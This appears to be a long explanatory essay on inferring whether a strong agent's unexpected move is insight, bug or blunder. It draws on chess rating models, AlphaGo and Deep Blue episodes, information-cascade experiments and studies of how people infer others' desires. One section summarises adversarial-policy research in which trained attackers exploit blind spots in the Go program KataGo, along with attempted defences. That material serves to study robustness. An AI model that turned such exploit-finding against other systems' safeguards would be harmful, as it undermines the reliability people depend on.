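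When players could choose whether to pay a fee to play, those who paid moved to better outcomes. Forward induction would explain this, since nobody would pay to lose money, so anyone who pays must expect the group to do better. But players also moved to better outcomes when they had to pay. An observer can't learn what players expect from a compulsory payment, just as an observer can't learn Deep Blue's ratings from a random draw. Part of the improvement must therefore have another cause, which Cachon and Camerer call loss-avoidance. People avoid choices that are sure to lose money and expect others to do the same. An observer who attributed the whole improvement to inferences about purpose would overestimate the amount of signalling.

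### What a track record adds

All of these calculations need an error rate, which the observer usually has to estimate from the agent's past moves. Chess data are unusually good for this because programs can evaluate every legal move in millions of recorded positions.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used the program Rybka 3 to rate players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. For each position the program listed the moves with their values. The model then gave every move a probability that depends on how far it falls behind the best one:

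pᵢ = p₁ raised to the power exp((δᵢ/s)^c)

Here p₁ is the probability that the player chooses the best move, and δᵢ is how much worse move i is than the best move. Two numbers describe the player. A lower *sensitivity* s means the player is better at noticing small differences in value. The *consistency* c mainly governs how often the player makes large mistakes. Values are measured in pawns, but the model shrinks differences when one side is well ahead or behind, because players then care less about them.

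Chess federations rate players on the Elo scale, which is based on results. *Four Data Science Curveballs* (Regan, 2016) gives rough landmarks: 600 for an adult beginner, 1400 for a club player, 2200 for a master, 2800 for world champions and over 3200 for computers. Regan and Haworth found that, in games from 2006 to 2009, players rated about 2700 chose the program's top-ranked move 56.3 per cent of the time and lost an average of 0.056 pawns per move on the adjusted scale. Players rated about 1600 chose it 42.9 per cent of the time and lost 0.137. The fitted numbers changed smoothly between these levels and were nearly the same for players with the same ratings in the 1970s and 1990s.

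The observer can use these figures to weigh insight against mistake. Suppose her analysis of a level position shows that the move played is half a pawn worse than the best one, and that a player makes the best move in such positions half the time. With the values fitted for players rated 2700 (s = 0.080, c = 0.513), the player would make this error about once in 1,000 turns. With the values for players rated 1600 (s = 0.168, c = 0.436), it would happen about once in 20.

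Now suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her analysis is wrong and the move is really the best, and that if it is, either player would find it half the time. The chance that her analysis is wrong rises to 83 per cent if the 2700 player makes the move, but only to 9 per cent if the 1600 player does. She should therefore believe the move is best if the 2700 player makes it, but still trust her analysis if the 1600 player does.

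The program's values may themselves be wrong. Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka 3, at the search depth they used, played at about 2650 to 2700. Some of the "errors" of players rated 2700 may therefore have been good moves that the program undervalued. In 2011 they could defend its judgement of weaker players with more confidence than its judgement of the best players.

### Learning about the player and the move together

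An observer who doesn't know the agent's skill has to infer it from the same moves she is trying to interpret. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her opponent is an expert who slips on 1 per cent of moves or a novice who slips on 20 per cent, and that both otherwise choose like optimisers. The opponent plays a move that an optimiser would choose once in 1,000 times. The move is much more likely to be a random slip if he is a novice, so the chance that he is an expert falls from 50 to 15 per cent. Her estimate of the move's value rises by 1.41, compared with 5.17 if she knew he was an expert.

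If she had first watched him play 20 moves without a slip, and would have noticed one, she would already have been 98.6 per cent sure he was an expert. After the same strange move she would still be 93 per cent sure, and her estimate of the move would rise by 4.84, mostly because of his record of ordinary moves.

A move that looks better than an observer expected should mainly change her opinion of the player. Suppose she already knows that a quiet king move is the only way to win, and that an expert finds it 60 per cent of the time and a novice 10 per cent. She thinks the player is equally likely to be either. If he plays it, she learns nothing new about the move, but the chance that he is an expert rises from 50 to 86 per cent. A move that looks worse than she expected should change her opinion of the position if his skill is well established, and of his skill if it isn't.

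Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan proposed in 2009 to rate players by Bayesian inference from their moves, and Regan later used his models to test for cheating. If a player's moves match a program's far more often than expected for his rating, he has either improved or had help, but an observer can't tell which from the moves alone.

How much the observer should revise her estimate also depends on the alternatives. Suppose Deep Blue gives up its queen and she rates the result at −5. If she thought Deep Blue had one good alternative, worth 2, then with β = 1 and the 1 per cent error rate she should raise her estimate of the sacrifice by 5.11 and look hard for a trap. If the best alternative was worth −4, she should raise it by only 1.31, because a player in a lost position gives up little by trying something desperate.

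Real mistakes also don't look like random draws. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (Regan, 2017) adds a measure called swing to the chess model. A move has positive swing if its worth emerges only late in the program's search, and negative swing if it looks good early on but turns out to be poor. With swing, the model can predict that a player will prefer an inferior move, and in many cases this prediction was correct. Swing also explains a puzzle in the earlier data. When a program rates two moves as exactly equal, human players more often choose the one it lists first, apparently because that move looked better earlier in the search.

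If mistakes are mostly attractive moves, an ugly move is less likely to be a mistake than the random model implies. Suppose one slip in 300, rather than one in 30, produces an ugly queen sacrifice. If an optimiser would play the sacrifice once in 10,000 times, the observer's revision rises from 2.11 to 6.89. A blunder that tempted the agent would probably have tempted the observer too, so she would have given it a fair probability beforehand. A move that looks dreadful at first glance is more likely to have a reason behind it when it comes from a player who has clearly had time to look.

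A strong agent's odd move can still be a mistake. Arbital says this is true even of chess programs, and that other kinds of agent deserve far less trust. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors already considered a mistake. The investors could not profit from correcting the error, so it could last for years. A reader of the article suggested Google Maps as a middle case, estimating that when its directions look stupid, there is about a 40 per cent chance that they are. On that figure, a driver should raise his opinion of the strange route 60 per cent as much as he would if the guide were infallible.

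### When the forecast is at fault

An observer who sees a move she thought nearly impossible should also consider that her estimate was wrong. Regan found such an error in his own extended model. The model fitted the overall statistics of 26,450 positions, from games between players rated around 2050, five to ten times as closely as the old model typically did. But in one opening position that 911 recorded games had reached, it gave a rook move a probability of 1 in 100 million, the lowest it could assign, although 94 of the 911 players had chosen that move.

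With a 1 per cent error rate and 30 legal moves, random slips should produce this rook move about 0.3 times in 911 games, far fewer than the 94 observed. Someone who trusted that forecast and applied the slip calculation would still call all 94 moves accidents. The old, cruder model had given the move a 7.5 per cent probability.

Regan's fitting method checked totals, such as how often players chose the second-best move, so it could give a move far too little probability in one position and make up for it in others. As with calibration, accurate totals are weak evidence that the forecast for a single position is right. Regan compares the fault to a box of 50 broken stopwatches, each stuck at a different time. If someone times 200 runners by drawing a watch at random for each, the recorded times can match the true spread very well, although no watch has measured any runner.

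The observer can include the chance that her own forecast was wrong in the calculation. Suppose she allows a 1 per cent chance that she overlooked something obvious, and that she would have given the move a 10 per cent chance had she noticed it. The agent then plays a move that she had given an optimiser a 1 in 100,000 chance of playing. With the agent's 1 per cent error rate, there is a 74 per cent chance that her forecast was faulty, a 25 per cent chance that the agent slipped, and less than a 1 per cent chance that her forecast was sound and the agent found something extraordinary. She should therefore look at the board again before she credits the agent with genius or takes the bishop.

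## What have unexpected moves in chess and Go turned out to mean?

Observers rarely learn the reason for an unexpected move. A few famous games are exceptions because the program's own ratings are on record or its builders later explained what happened. Some of the moves were insights, one came from a bug, and others exposed a blind spot in a program far stronger than any human.

Several of these cases come from Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely.

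### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history. On move 37 of game 2, AlphaGo surprised the professional commentators with a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Most professionals would not have considered the move in that position.

Commentators said some of AlphaGo's moves looked like mistakes at first, and move 37 became the best-known example. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, called it creative and unique. Lee took unusually long to reply, and AlphaGo won.

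Google reported afterwards that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". AlphaGo had first learned from about 30 million moves by strong players on an internet server, and the figure presumably comes from the part of the program that learned to predict them. AlphaGo's own chance of playing the move was a different number, and may have been high. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out that after training, the only randomness left was in the lines of play the program sampled during its search. That search favoured moves a human was likely to play, so Bailey argues that AlphaGo must have given move 37 a very high value to choose it despite the low probability that a human would.

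The distinction affects how much an observer should revise. An observer predicting a human would give move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is a surprise of 9.21. Suppose a second observer expected AlphaGo to play outside the human repertoire once in 50 turns, and saw 20 equally likely places for such a move. She would give move 37 a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is a surprise of 6.91. With Gumbel errors, her revision would be a quarter smaller than the first observer's.

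Even an observer who used the human figure had no good reason to call the move a slip. The board had 325 empty points, so a random slip would rarely have landed on that point. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the earlier mixture calculation gives a 76 per cent chance that AlphaGo chose the move deliberately.

There is therefore good evidence that AlphaGo rated move 37 highly, but weaker evidence that the move was good, because AlphaGo won four of the five games and would probably have won this one anyway. Suppose AlphaGo had an 85 per cent chance of winning if the move was good and a 75 per cent chance if it was poor. An observer who initially thought these equally likely should be only 53 per cent sure that the move was good after seeing AlphaGo win.

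Later in the same game, move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and the commentators took it for a blatant mistake. Observers who judged the move by points misread it, because AlphaGo was built to maximise its probability of winning, whatever the margin. It would prefer a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half to an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. An Younggil, another professional, suggested that a slack-looking move from AlphaGo might be better viewed as "a declaration of victory".

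Lee revised his opinion of AlphaGo as well as of its moves. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that he had thought it was merely a machine, but that one of its moves changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

### Lee's move 78

Yudkowsky (2016) applied the idea of instrumental efficiency to the match in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, which he wrote after game 2 and posted while AlphaGo was winning game 3. He wrote, "The human pros thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. Ha ha." In his view, professionals who disagreed with one of AlphaGo's moves should assume that they had misjudged the options.

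Game 4 reversed the roles, with Lee as the agent and AlphaGo as the observer. Lee had lost the first three games, and by the middle of this one commentators had begun to think his position was hopeless. With move 78 he wedged a white stone into the centre. According to Google, the chance of a human playing this move was also 1 in 10,000. Gu Li, a top professional, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it at all.

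AlphaGo's estimate of its chances barely reflected the danger at first. When it played move 79, a poor reply, it still put its chance of winning at about 70 per cent. The estimate collapsed only at move 87, and AlphaGo then made a series of very bad moves, up to move 101. It resigned games only when it put its chance of winning below 20 per cent, and it resigned this one after move 180.

David Ormerod, who analysed the match for the site Go Game Guru, suspected a known weakness in this kind of search. To save time, the program drops lines of play that look unimportant, and it can drop one that decides the game. In June 2016 Aja Huang of DeepMind reported that the team had fixed the problem and that the corrected program answered move 78 accurately and kept its lead.

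The move won only because Lee's opponent answered it badly. Lee presumably rated it above his other options, but he was still behind when he played it. Although he went on to win the game, an observer who took the move as a sign that he was already doing well would have been wrong.

AlphaGo's moves from 87 to 101 looked bad. An observer who followed Yudkowsky's rule and believed AlphaGo was efficient would have been misled into looking for hidden depth in them. Ormerod considered them typical mistakes of programs that search the way AlphaGo does. AlphaGo also made what DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called a "bad mistake" early in game 5, which it won.

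Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying game 4 had "at least partially invalidated" it. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. He still thought the original argument held for chess, where programs had long been far ahead of humans, and he expected stronger Go programs without such bugs to settle the question within a few years.

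### Deep Blue's rook move

Deep Blue was already losing the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov when its bug appeared. At move 44, the natural choice was a rook move that would have prolonged the game, but Deep Blue moved a rook to a different square, which lost at once.

The statistician Nate Silver later speculated that this move led Kasparov to overestimate the program. On Silver's account, Kasparov believed Deep Blue had searched deeply enough to find that the natural move also lost, and so had no reason to prefer it.

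Hyatt, a computer scientist, at first called the story nonsense in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, and asked who would program a chess engine to choose a random move. According to another contributor, he had also suggested that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could see, which would have meant an extremely deep search. This is the same generous reading that Silver attributed to Kasparov's side.

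A third contributor then quoted *Behind Deep Blue* by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine. Hsu wrote that Deep Blue had intended the natural move, but a bug involving the program's time management made it play the other one. The bug could produce a random move, and it had made a smaller version of the program throw away a pawn in a training match against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. A colleague of Hsu's fixed it on the night after game 1. Hyatt checked his own copy of the book and accepted that the bug was real.

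Hsu's team and Kasparov's side saw the same move, but Hsu's team had far more reason to suspect an error because it had been trying to fix the bug for over a month.

It is less certain whether the move influenced the match. Hyatt still considered that part of the story idle speculation, and other contributors could not recall Kasparov saying that game 1, which he had won, had unsettled him. One of them thought the bug might still help explain why Kasparov resigned game 2 in a position he might have drawn. Hsu's book discusses the rook move that led to this resignation under the heading "A Bad Move That Wins".

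Game 2 also contains a rare case in which the program's log shows what an unexpected choice meant. Hyatt reports that Kasparov was convinced a certain queen move won a pawn and that any computer would play it. When Deep Blue moved its bishop instead, Kasparov suspected that a human had intervened.

The log, which Hyatt reproduced, gives a more ordinary explanation. At a search depth of ten, Deep Blue rated the queen move highest, at 55, apparently in hundredths of a pawn. One level deeper, that rating dropped to 32, and the bishop move overtook it with 37. Hyatt found the same pattern when he tested a modern program, Crafty. It rated the queen move at 1.13 pawns until a deeper search cut this to 0.51, and then rated the bishop move above it at 0.70.

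Deep Blue had found a flaw in the queen move that Kasparov expected. It rated the move it played, which shook Kasparov, at 37, but a few minutes earlier it had rated the queen move at 55. An observer who expected the queen move and knew its earlier rating should therefore have slightly lowered her estimate of how well Deep Blue was doing.

### Attacks on KataGo

The stronger Go programs that Yudkowsky was waiting for arrived, but they had blind spots too. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an attacking program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but its search could use KataGo's network to predict the replies.

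An observer of one of these games would have expected KataGo to win easily. The attacker plays so oddly that it loses to human amateurs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website of the games, describes one in which the attacker leaves behind stones that appear dead. From move 74 it uses them to surround a KataGo group, which takes more than a hundred further moves. The researchers call this the cyclic attack because the group loops round and connects to itself.

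A person who noticed the danger would have expected KataGo to rescue the group while it still could, but KataGo played elsewhere. If she had trusted the program as Yudkowsky recommended, she would have decided that the group was safe for some reason she couldn't see. KataGo's own estimate would have supported that conclusion, since it typically put the program's chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the group.

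KataGo did rate its moves above rescuing the group, so the inference about its value estimates was correct, but the estimates were wrong. In this kind of position, KataGo is not efficient even relative to amateurs, because they can see the mistake and would avoid it.

Searching more positions made KataGo lose less often, but it still lost most of its games. KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move, yet Wang and colleagues beat it at that setting in 97 per cent of 1,000 games. When it searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72 per cent of 50 games. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he also won after giving it a head start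 of nine stones.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more cyclic positions.
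- They ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program learned to beat the attacker.
- They built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the old kind was the cause.

New attackers beat all the defences. The table gives win rates from both papers, plus one further result from *Adversarial policies in Go*. The attackers differ from row to row, so the rates are not directly comparable across defences.

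| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
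| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks still used a cyclic group, with differences that people barely notice. A reader's comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, suggests that cyclic attacks keep working because KataGo learns mostly by playing against itself, and cyclic groups are rare in those games. On this account, what it learns about ordinary fights between large groups doesn't carry over to cyclic ones, so many separate flaws remain, and each new attacker finds and exploits one or two of them.

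Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness, which the "gift" attack exploits. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from capturing one back. The attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, which is still superhuman play, but it worked less well against deeper searches. Giving away the stones was a mistake, though an observer who knew the program was superhuman would naturally look for a trap.

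The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one fixed attacker is easy, and they think that training against enough different attacks might eventually work. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, training to fix blind spots was continuing through 2025, and KataGo released strong new networks in March and April 2026, newer than any Tseng and colleagues tested.

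### How common are such moves?

Famous cases show that an unexpected move can be an insight, a bug or a blind spot, but not how often it is each. People remember move 37 because it was striking and AlphaGo won. If AlphaGo had lost game 2, commentators might have remembered it as an early sign of trouble.

Even a probability of 1 in 10,000 is less remarkable than it sounds, because it applies to one particular move and most positions in Go offer many moves that unlikely. Suppose that on a typical turn 100 of the empty points each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. A human would then choose one of them about once every 100 turns. The five games between AlphaGo and Lee lasted 1,033 moves in total, and two of those moves became famous. If both sides had played like typical humans, about ten moves would have been as unlikely as move 37.

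The attacks on KataGo have the opposite bias, because the researchers searched for positions in which it fails. Their attacker's 97 per cent win rate measures how reliably it can steer a game into such a position, and has little to do with how often KataGo errs in ordinary games. Go players had played against KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them.

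To estimate a frequency, researchers have to sample positions without regard to how the game turned out. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, though their goal was to train a program to compose chess puzzles. They needed to measure how counter-intuitive a position's best move is, so they used a shallow search to represent a player's first impression and a deep search to represent the truth. The score depends mainly on how deep the chess program Stockfish must search before it settles on its final answer. It is slightly lower if the move captures something, since captures are easy to spot.

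The researchers applied the measure to a million positions from ordinary games on Lichess, a free chess site, and a million from the site's puzzles. They also recorded how often one move was clearly the best, meaning that it led the second-best move by at least 0.5 on a scale of winning chances.

| | Ordinary games | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| One move is clearly best | 4.32% | 95.25% |
| The best move is counter-intuitive | 0.71% | 2.25% |
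| Both | 0.03% | 2.14% |

In ordinary games, about one position in 3,300 (0.03 per cent) has a single clearly best move that is also counter-intuitive. If each player makes 40 moves, that is about one position every 40 games. The hidden-tactic example assumed that 1 per cent of moves were hidden wins, which now looks too high for games at this level. The 0.03 per cent rate is roughly what we would expect if the two properties were unrelated (4.32 per cent of 0.71 per cent). So the best move doesn't seem to be counter-intuitive more often in positions where a single move matters most than in other positions.

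An observer can use these rates to make a first estimate of whether an odd move is an insight or a mistake. Suppose a strong player finds the best move in half of the counter-intuitive positions and makes an odd-looking mistake in 1 per cent of all positions. Then about 26 per cent of the player's odd-looking moves are insights. If the player makes such mistakes in only 1 in 1,000 positions, the share rises to 78 per cent.

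The measure is imperfect. Feng and colleagues tuned it on 84 hand-picked positions and checked it on 41 others, about half of which people had judged counter-intuitive. It scored 0.74 for ranking the counter-intuitive positions above the rest, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one would score about 0.5. When they trained their program to compose puzzles that did well on the measure, it sometimes exploited weaknesses in Stockfish. For example, it let the defender give pointless checks, which made the position harder for the engine but no more interesting to people.

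Eight strong players also rated 40 puzzles, ten from each of four sources, from 0 to 3 for how counter-intuitive they were. Puzzles from chess books averaged 2.05 and those from Lichess 1.70. Puzzles the researchers' program composed averaged 1.98 when a computer picked them and 2.12 when experienced players helped to choose them. But every puzzle in the study had passed the computer's test for counter-intuitiveness, so the ratings can't show how well that test separates surprising moves from ordinary ones. The raters also didn't see any odd-looking moves that were simply bad, which are what an observer most needs to tell apart from insights.

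## How well do people draw the inference?

Economists have tested this inference by having people watch each other choose. In the standard model, people choose one after another between two options, A and B. One option is better for everybody, and each person has some private evidence about which it is. Each also sees what the earlier people chose, but not their evidence. After a run of A choices, the next people may choose A even if their own evidence favors B, which economists call a herd. If someone in a herd then chooses B, the next person has to decide what to infer from that choice.

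Suppose the earlier choices make A four times as likely as B to be the better option. The next person knows this and picks B. If he is rational, his private evidence must favour B by more than 4 to 1, because with anything weaker he would still have picked A. The observer can't see that evidence, but any evidence that would lead the person to pick B is more than four times as likely if B is better than if A is, so the same is true of the choice itself. Multiplying the earlier odds for B, 1 to 4, by this ratio gives new odds that favour B.

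According to the overturning principle, a single switch to B is enough to reverse the public belief about which option is better, no matter how many people have already chosen A. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) credits the principle to Sørensen's 1996 work and to Smith and Sørensen's *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (2000). In this setting, the observer learns about the options' true value as well as the chooser's estimates, because everyone has the same goal and the chooser's evidence is real.

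An example in Ohio State University's lecture notes on Smith and Sørensen's article shows how much an unexpected choice should shift an observer's beliefs. Private evidence in the example is usually weak, but there is no limit to how strong it can be. At public odds of 4 to 1 for A, a rational person picks B 4 per cent of the time if A is better and 36 per cent of the time if B is better. Seeing someone pick B therefore multiplies the odds for B by nine, which turns 4 to 1 for A into 2.25 to 1 for B. Seeing another person pick A would only raise the odds for A to 6 to 1.

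A longer herd barely changes the result. When the odds are 100 to 1 for A, someone breaks the herd only about once in 3,400 turns, but a break still moves the odds to 2.01 to 1 for B.

### When some people choose at random

The principle relies on everyone being rational. According to the lecture notes, a person who leaves a herd may have strong evidence, have made a mistake, or have different tastes. Smith and Sørensen's model allows for people who ignore the evidence. The table shows the odds after one person picks B, assuming that a known share of people toss a coin and everyone else chooses as in the example.

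| Share who toss a coin | Odds after one B, if they were 4 to 1 for A | Odds after one B, if they were 100 to 1 for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 to 1 for B | 2.01 to 1 for B |
| 1% | 2.03 to 1 for B | 21 to 1 for A |
| 10% | 1.09 to 1 for B | 74 to 1 for A |
| 20% | 1.36 to 1 for A | 86 to 1 for A |

When the odds start at 4 to 1, the reversal occurs as long as fewer than about 12 per cent of people choose by tossing a coin. When the odds start at 100 to 1, one coin-tosser in 5,000 is enough to prevent it, because a choice that surprising is better explained as an accident, like a slip in chess.

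Differences in taste can stop people learning anything from each other's choices. The lecture notes give the example of a Texas highway that splits into a high road and a low road. One is better for drivers to Houston and the other for drivers to Dallas, but nobody is sure which is which. Seventy per cent of the drivers are going to Houston, so if everyone knew the answer, the busier road would be the Houston road. But while drivers are unsure, the share taking the high road can be the same whichever city it suits. A newcomer then learns nothing from the traffic, and everyone continues to rely on private evidence. Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning and found that it can persist.

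### Who breaks a herd?

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the model experimentally in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. Urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held two marked *b* and one marked *a*. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six participants each drew one ball in private and then guessed the urn aloud in turn. They earned $2 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one.

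Each ball drawn favours one urn by 2 to 1. If the first two people guess A, and each would have guessed B after drawing a *b*, their guesses favour A by 4 to 1. A third person who draws a *b* should still guess A, since the odds remain 2 to 1 in its favour. In this version, no rational person leaves a herd, and the theory doesn't specify what an observer should infer if someone does.

Some people left the herd anyway. Those whose ball contradicted the herd followed it only about 70 per cent of the time, and nearly 5 per cent of those whose ball agreed with the herd also went against it. If these rates hold in a herd with odds of 4 to 1 for A, a guess of B is about 1.6 times as likely when urn B is the right one. The observer's odds for A should therefore drop to about 2.5 to 1, which still favours A. Hung and Plott repeated the experiment in *Information Cascades*, and herds formed again.

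Six guesses leave little time to see what happens after someone breaks a herd. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues therefore ran sequences of 20 and 40 guesses with students at Caltech and UCLA. Each ball pointed to the right urn with probability 5/9 or 6/9. A correct guess earned $1.00 and a wrong one $0.10. The standard theory predicts that a herd, once formed, lasts to the end, but somebody broke it in 297 of the 322 sequences.

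In 84 per cent of the breaks, on average, the person who broke the herd held a ball that contradicted it. By the standard theory, these people had made a mistake, but an observer who dismissed every break as random error would have missed the evidence that the breaks revealed.

When someone broke from the herd, the next person seems to have used that information. According to Goeree and colleagues, someone who sees a break should be close to indifferent between the two urns if their own ball contradicts the herd, and should return to the herd's choice if their ball supports it. In their data, about 57 per cent of people with contrary balls followed the break, compared with only about 10 per cent of those with supporting balls. Breaks also helped the group correct itself. After a break, the next herd was on the right urn 21 per cent of the time if the previous herd had been wrong, and on the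 wrong urn less than 6 per cent of the time if the previous herd had been right.

A much simpler rule, "follow your own signal", would produce some of the same behaviour. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people in herds reason as Bayes' rule requires, and found that the simpler rule explained their data much better. In Goeree and colleagues' experiment, more than three quarters of the choices just after a break matched the chooser's own ball. A participant who ignored everyone else would have looked sensible at that moment. But the simpler rule can't explain why 43 per cent of people with contrary balls went back to the herd, so at least some of them gave weight to other people's choices.

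### The lamp and the blanket

The inference also depends on what else the agent could have done. A well-known experiment suggested that children grasp this before they can talk.

In 1988 Andrew Meltzoff showed that two thirds of the 14-month-olds who saw an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead copied her a week later. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király gave the adult a reason to use her head in one version of the experiment. The adult pretended to be cold and wrapped herself in a blanket. Some infants saw her hold the blanket with both hands while she leaned forward and touched the lamp. Others saw her do this with her hands free and resting on the table. A week later, 69 per cent of the infants who had seen free hands used their heads, compared with 21 per cent of those who had seen occupied hands.

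Gergely and colleagues argued that the infants had judged whether the action was sensible. An adult with free hands could have used them, so she must have had some reason to prefer her head. An adult holding a blanket had no better option, so her choice was no evidence that using the head is worthwhile. If the infants reasoned like this, they concluded nothing about the value of an action from a forced choice, as the general formula for the revision requires.

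Other researchers have replicated the difference. Norbert Zmyj and colleagues reported in 2009 that 12-month-olds copied the head touch more often when the adult's hands were free, although 9-month-olds did not. Researchers disagree about the cause. Markus Paulus and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that infants need to put their hands down to lean forward without falling over, so they could make the movement shown by the adult with free hands but not the one shown by the adult with the blanket. They tested 95 infants in five conditions, and whether the infants could match the movement to their own abilities explained the results better than whether the action looked efficient.

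Miriam Beisert and colleagues suggested in 2012 that an adult clutching a blanket simply distracts infants. When they changed how eye-catching the surroundings were in the two original conditions, the infants did the opposite of what Gergely and colleagues' rational imitation account predicts. The original groups were also small, at about a dozen infants each. The lamp experiment is therefore good evidence that infants copy selectively, but rather weak evidence that they infer why an adult passed up an easier option.

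### Reading desires from a walk to lunch

Adults are easier to test because they can report what they infer. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Chris Baker and colleagues showed people short animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but it has only two parking spaces. A building hides one of the spaces from where the student starts.

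In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck from the start. He walks past it and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck in the other space, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had hoped to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though he never saw it. An observer who considered only his final choice would have said that Korean food was his favourite.

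Baker and colleagues compared these judgements with a Bayesian model. The model assumes that the student plans his route to get the food he wants, given what he can see and what he believes, and it infers his desires and beliefs from that route. Its inferences correlated with people's average ratings at above 0.9 for both desires and beliefs.

Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp tested single choices in the same year, in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*. Participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Someone who turns down a bag of several sweets for a bag with a single toffee reveals a stronger liking for toffee than someone who takes a bag that has toffee and everything else in it, because the first person gives up more. A model that inverted a decision-making rule ranked the choices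 in an order close to the participants' own. In another of their experiments, participants allowed for choosers sometimes failing to pick the best option.

Language models draw similar conclusions. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2025), Ryan Liu and colleagues compared several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with human data. When the models inferred preferences from other people's choices, their answers correlated strongly with those of human participants. But their predictions of how people would choose between gambles followed expected value more closely than people's actual choices do. An observer with that bias will find reasons behind choices that were only mistakes. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

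High correlations with the Bayesian model show that people know which choices are more revealing, but not that they revise their judgments by the right amount. If someone always revised by half the right amount, their revisions would still correlate perfectly with the model's. To find out whether people revise enough, researchers need a task in which the right amount is known.

### Too little or too much?

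Herding experiments provide such a task, since a person's own ball and other people's choices are evidence about the same urn. Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 of these experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Wisdom Of Others*, reports that the data contained 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. For each situation that recurred, with the same earlier choices and the same ball, Weizsäcker counted how often going against the ball would have been right.

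A participant who judged the evidence correctly would go against the ball as soon as it was more likely wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. Most people failed to follow others when that was the better choice. Hanson suggested that people rely on their own clues partly because copying others makes them look unsure of themselves. One of his readers thought it more plausible that they trust other people's information half as much as their own.

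Goeree and colleagues' estimates also suggest that people trust their own ball too much. Their model of behaviour fitted much better when it let people count their own ball as more than one ball. The best-fitting number was about 2.5, or 1.8 if the model also let some participants be less sophisticated than others. This overconfidence helps later observers learn faster, because overconfident people's choices reveal the ball they drew.

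Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on Weizsäcker's article, argued that his method exaggerates the bias. Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy of the balls from the recorded rounds, while the participants had been told the true figures. In a small sample, chance can make a ball look more or less reliable than it is. Ziegelmeyer and his colleagues simulated players who understood each other's behaviour perfectly and only made random errors in choosing. By Weizsäcker's method, even these players seemed reluctant to follow others, and appeared to do so only once their own ball had a 56 to 66 per cent chance of being wrong.

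With the true figures, and a slightly different set of 13 experiments, the bias shrank but did not disappear. Participants went against their own ball half the time when it had a 61 per cent chance of being wrong. In Weizsäcker's analysis, that chance had to be 68 per cent. They made the better choice 60 per cent of the time when they should have followed others, up from 44 per cent in Weizsäcker's analysis, and 92 per cent of the time when they should have followed their own ball.

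Ziegelmeyer and colleagues called this moderate success because, when participants should have followed others, they still earned 87 per cent of what the best choices would have earned them. That figure makes their choices look slightly better than they were, because if the better guess is right 65 per cent of the time, a person who tosses a coin earns 77 per cent as much as a person who always makes that guess.

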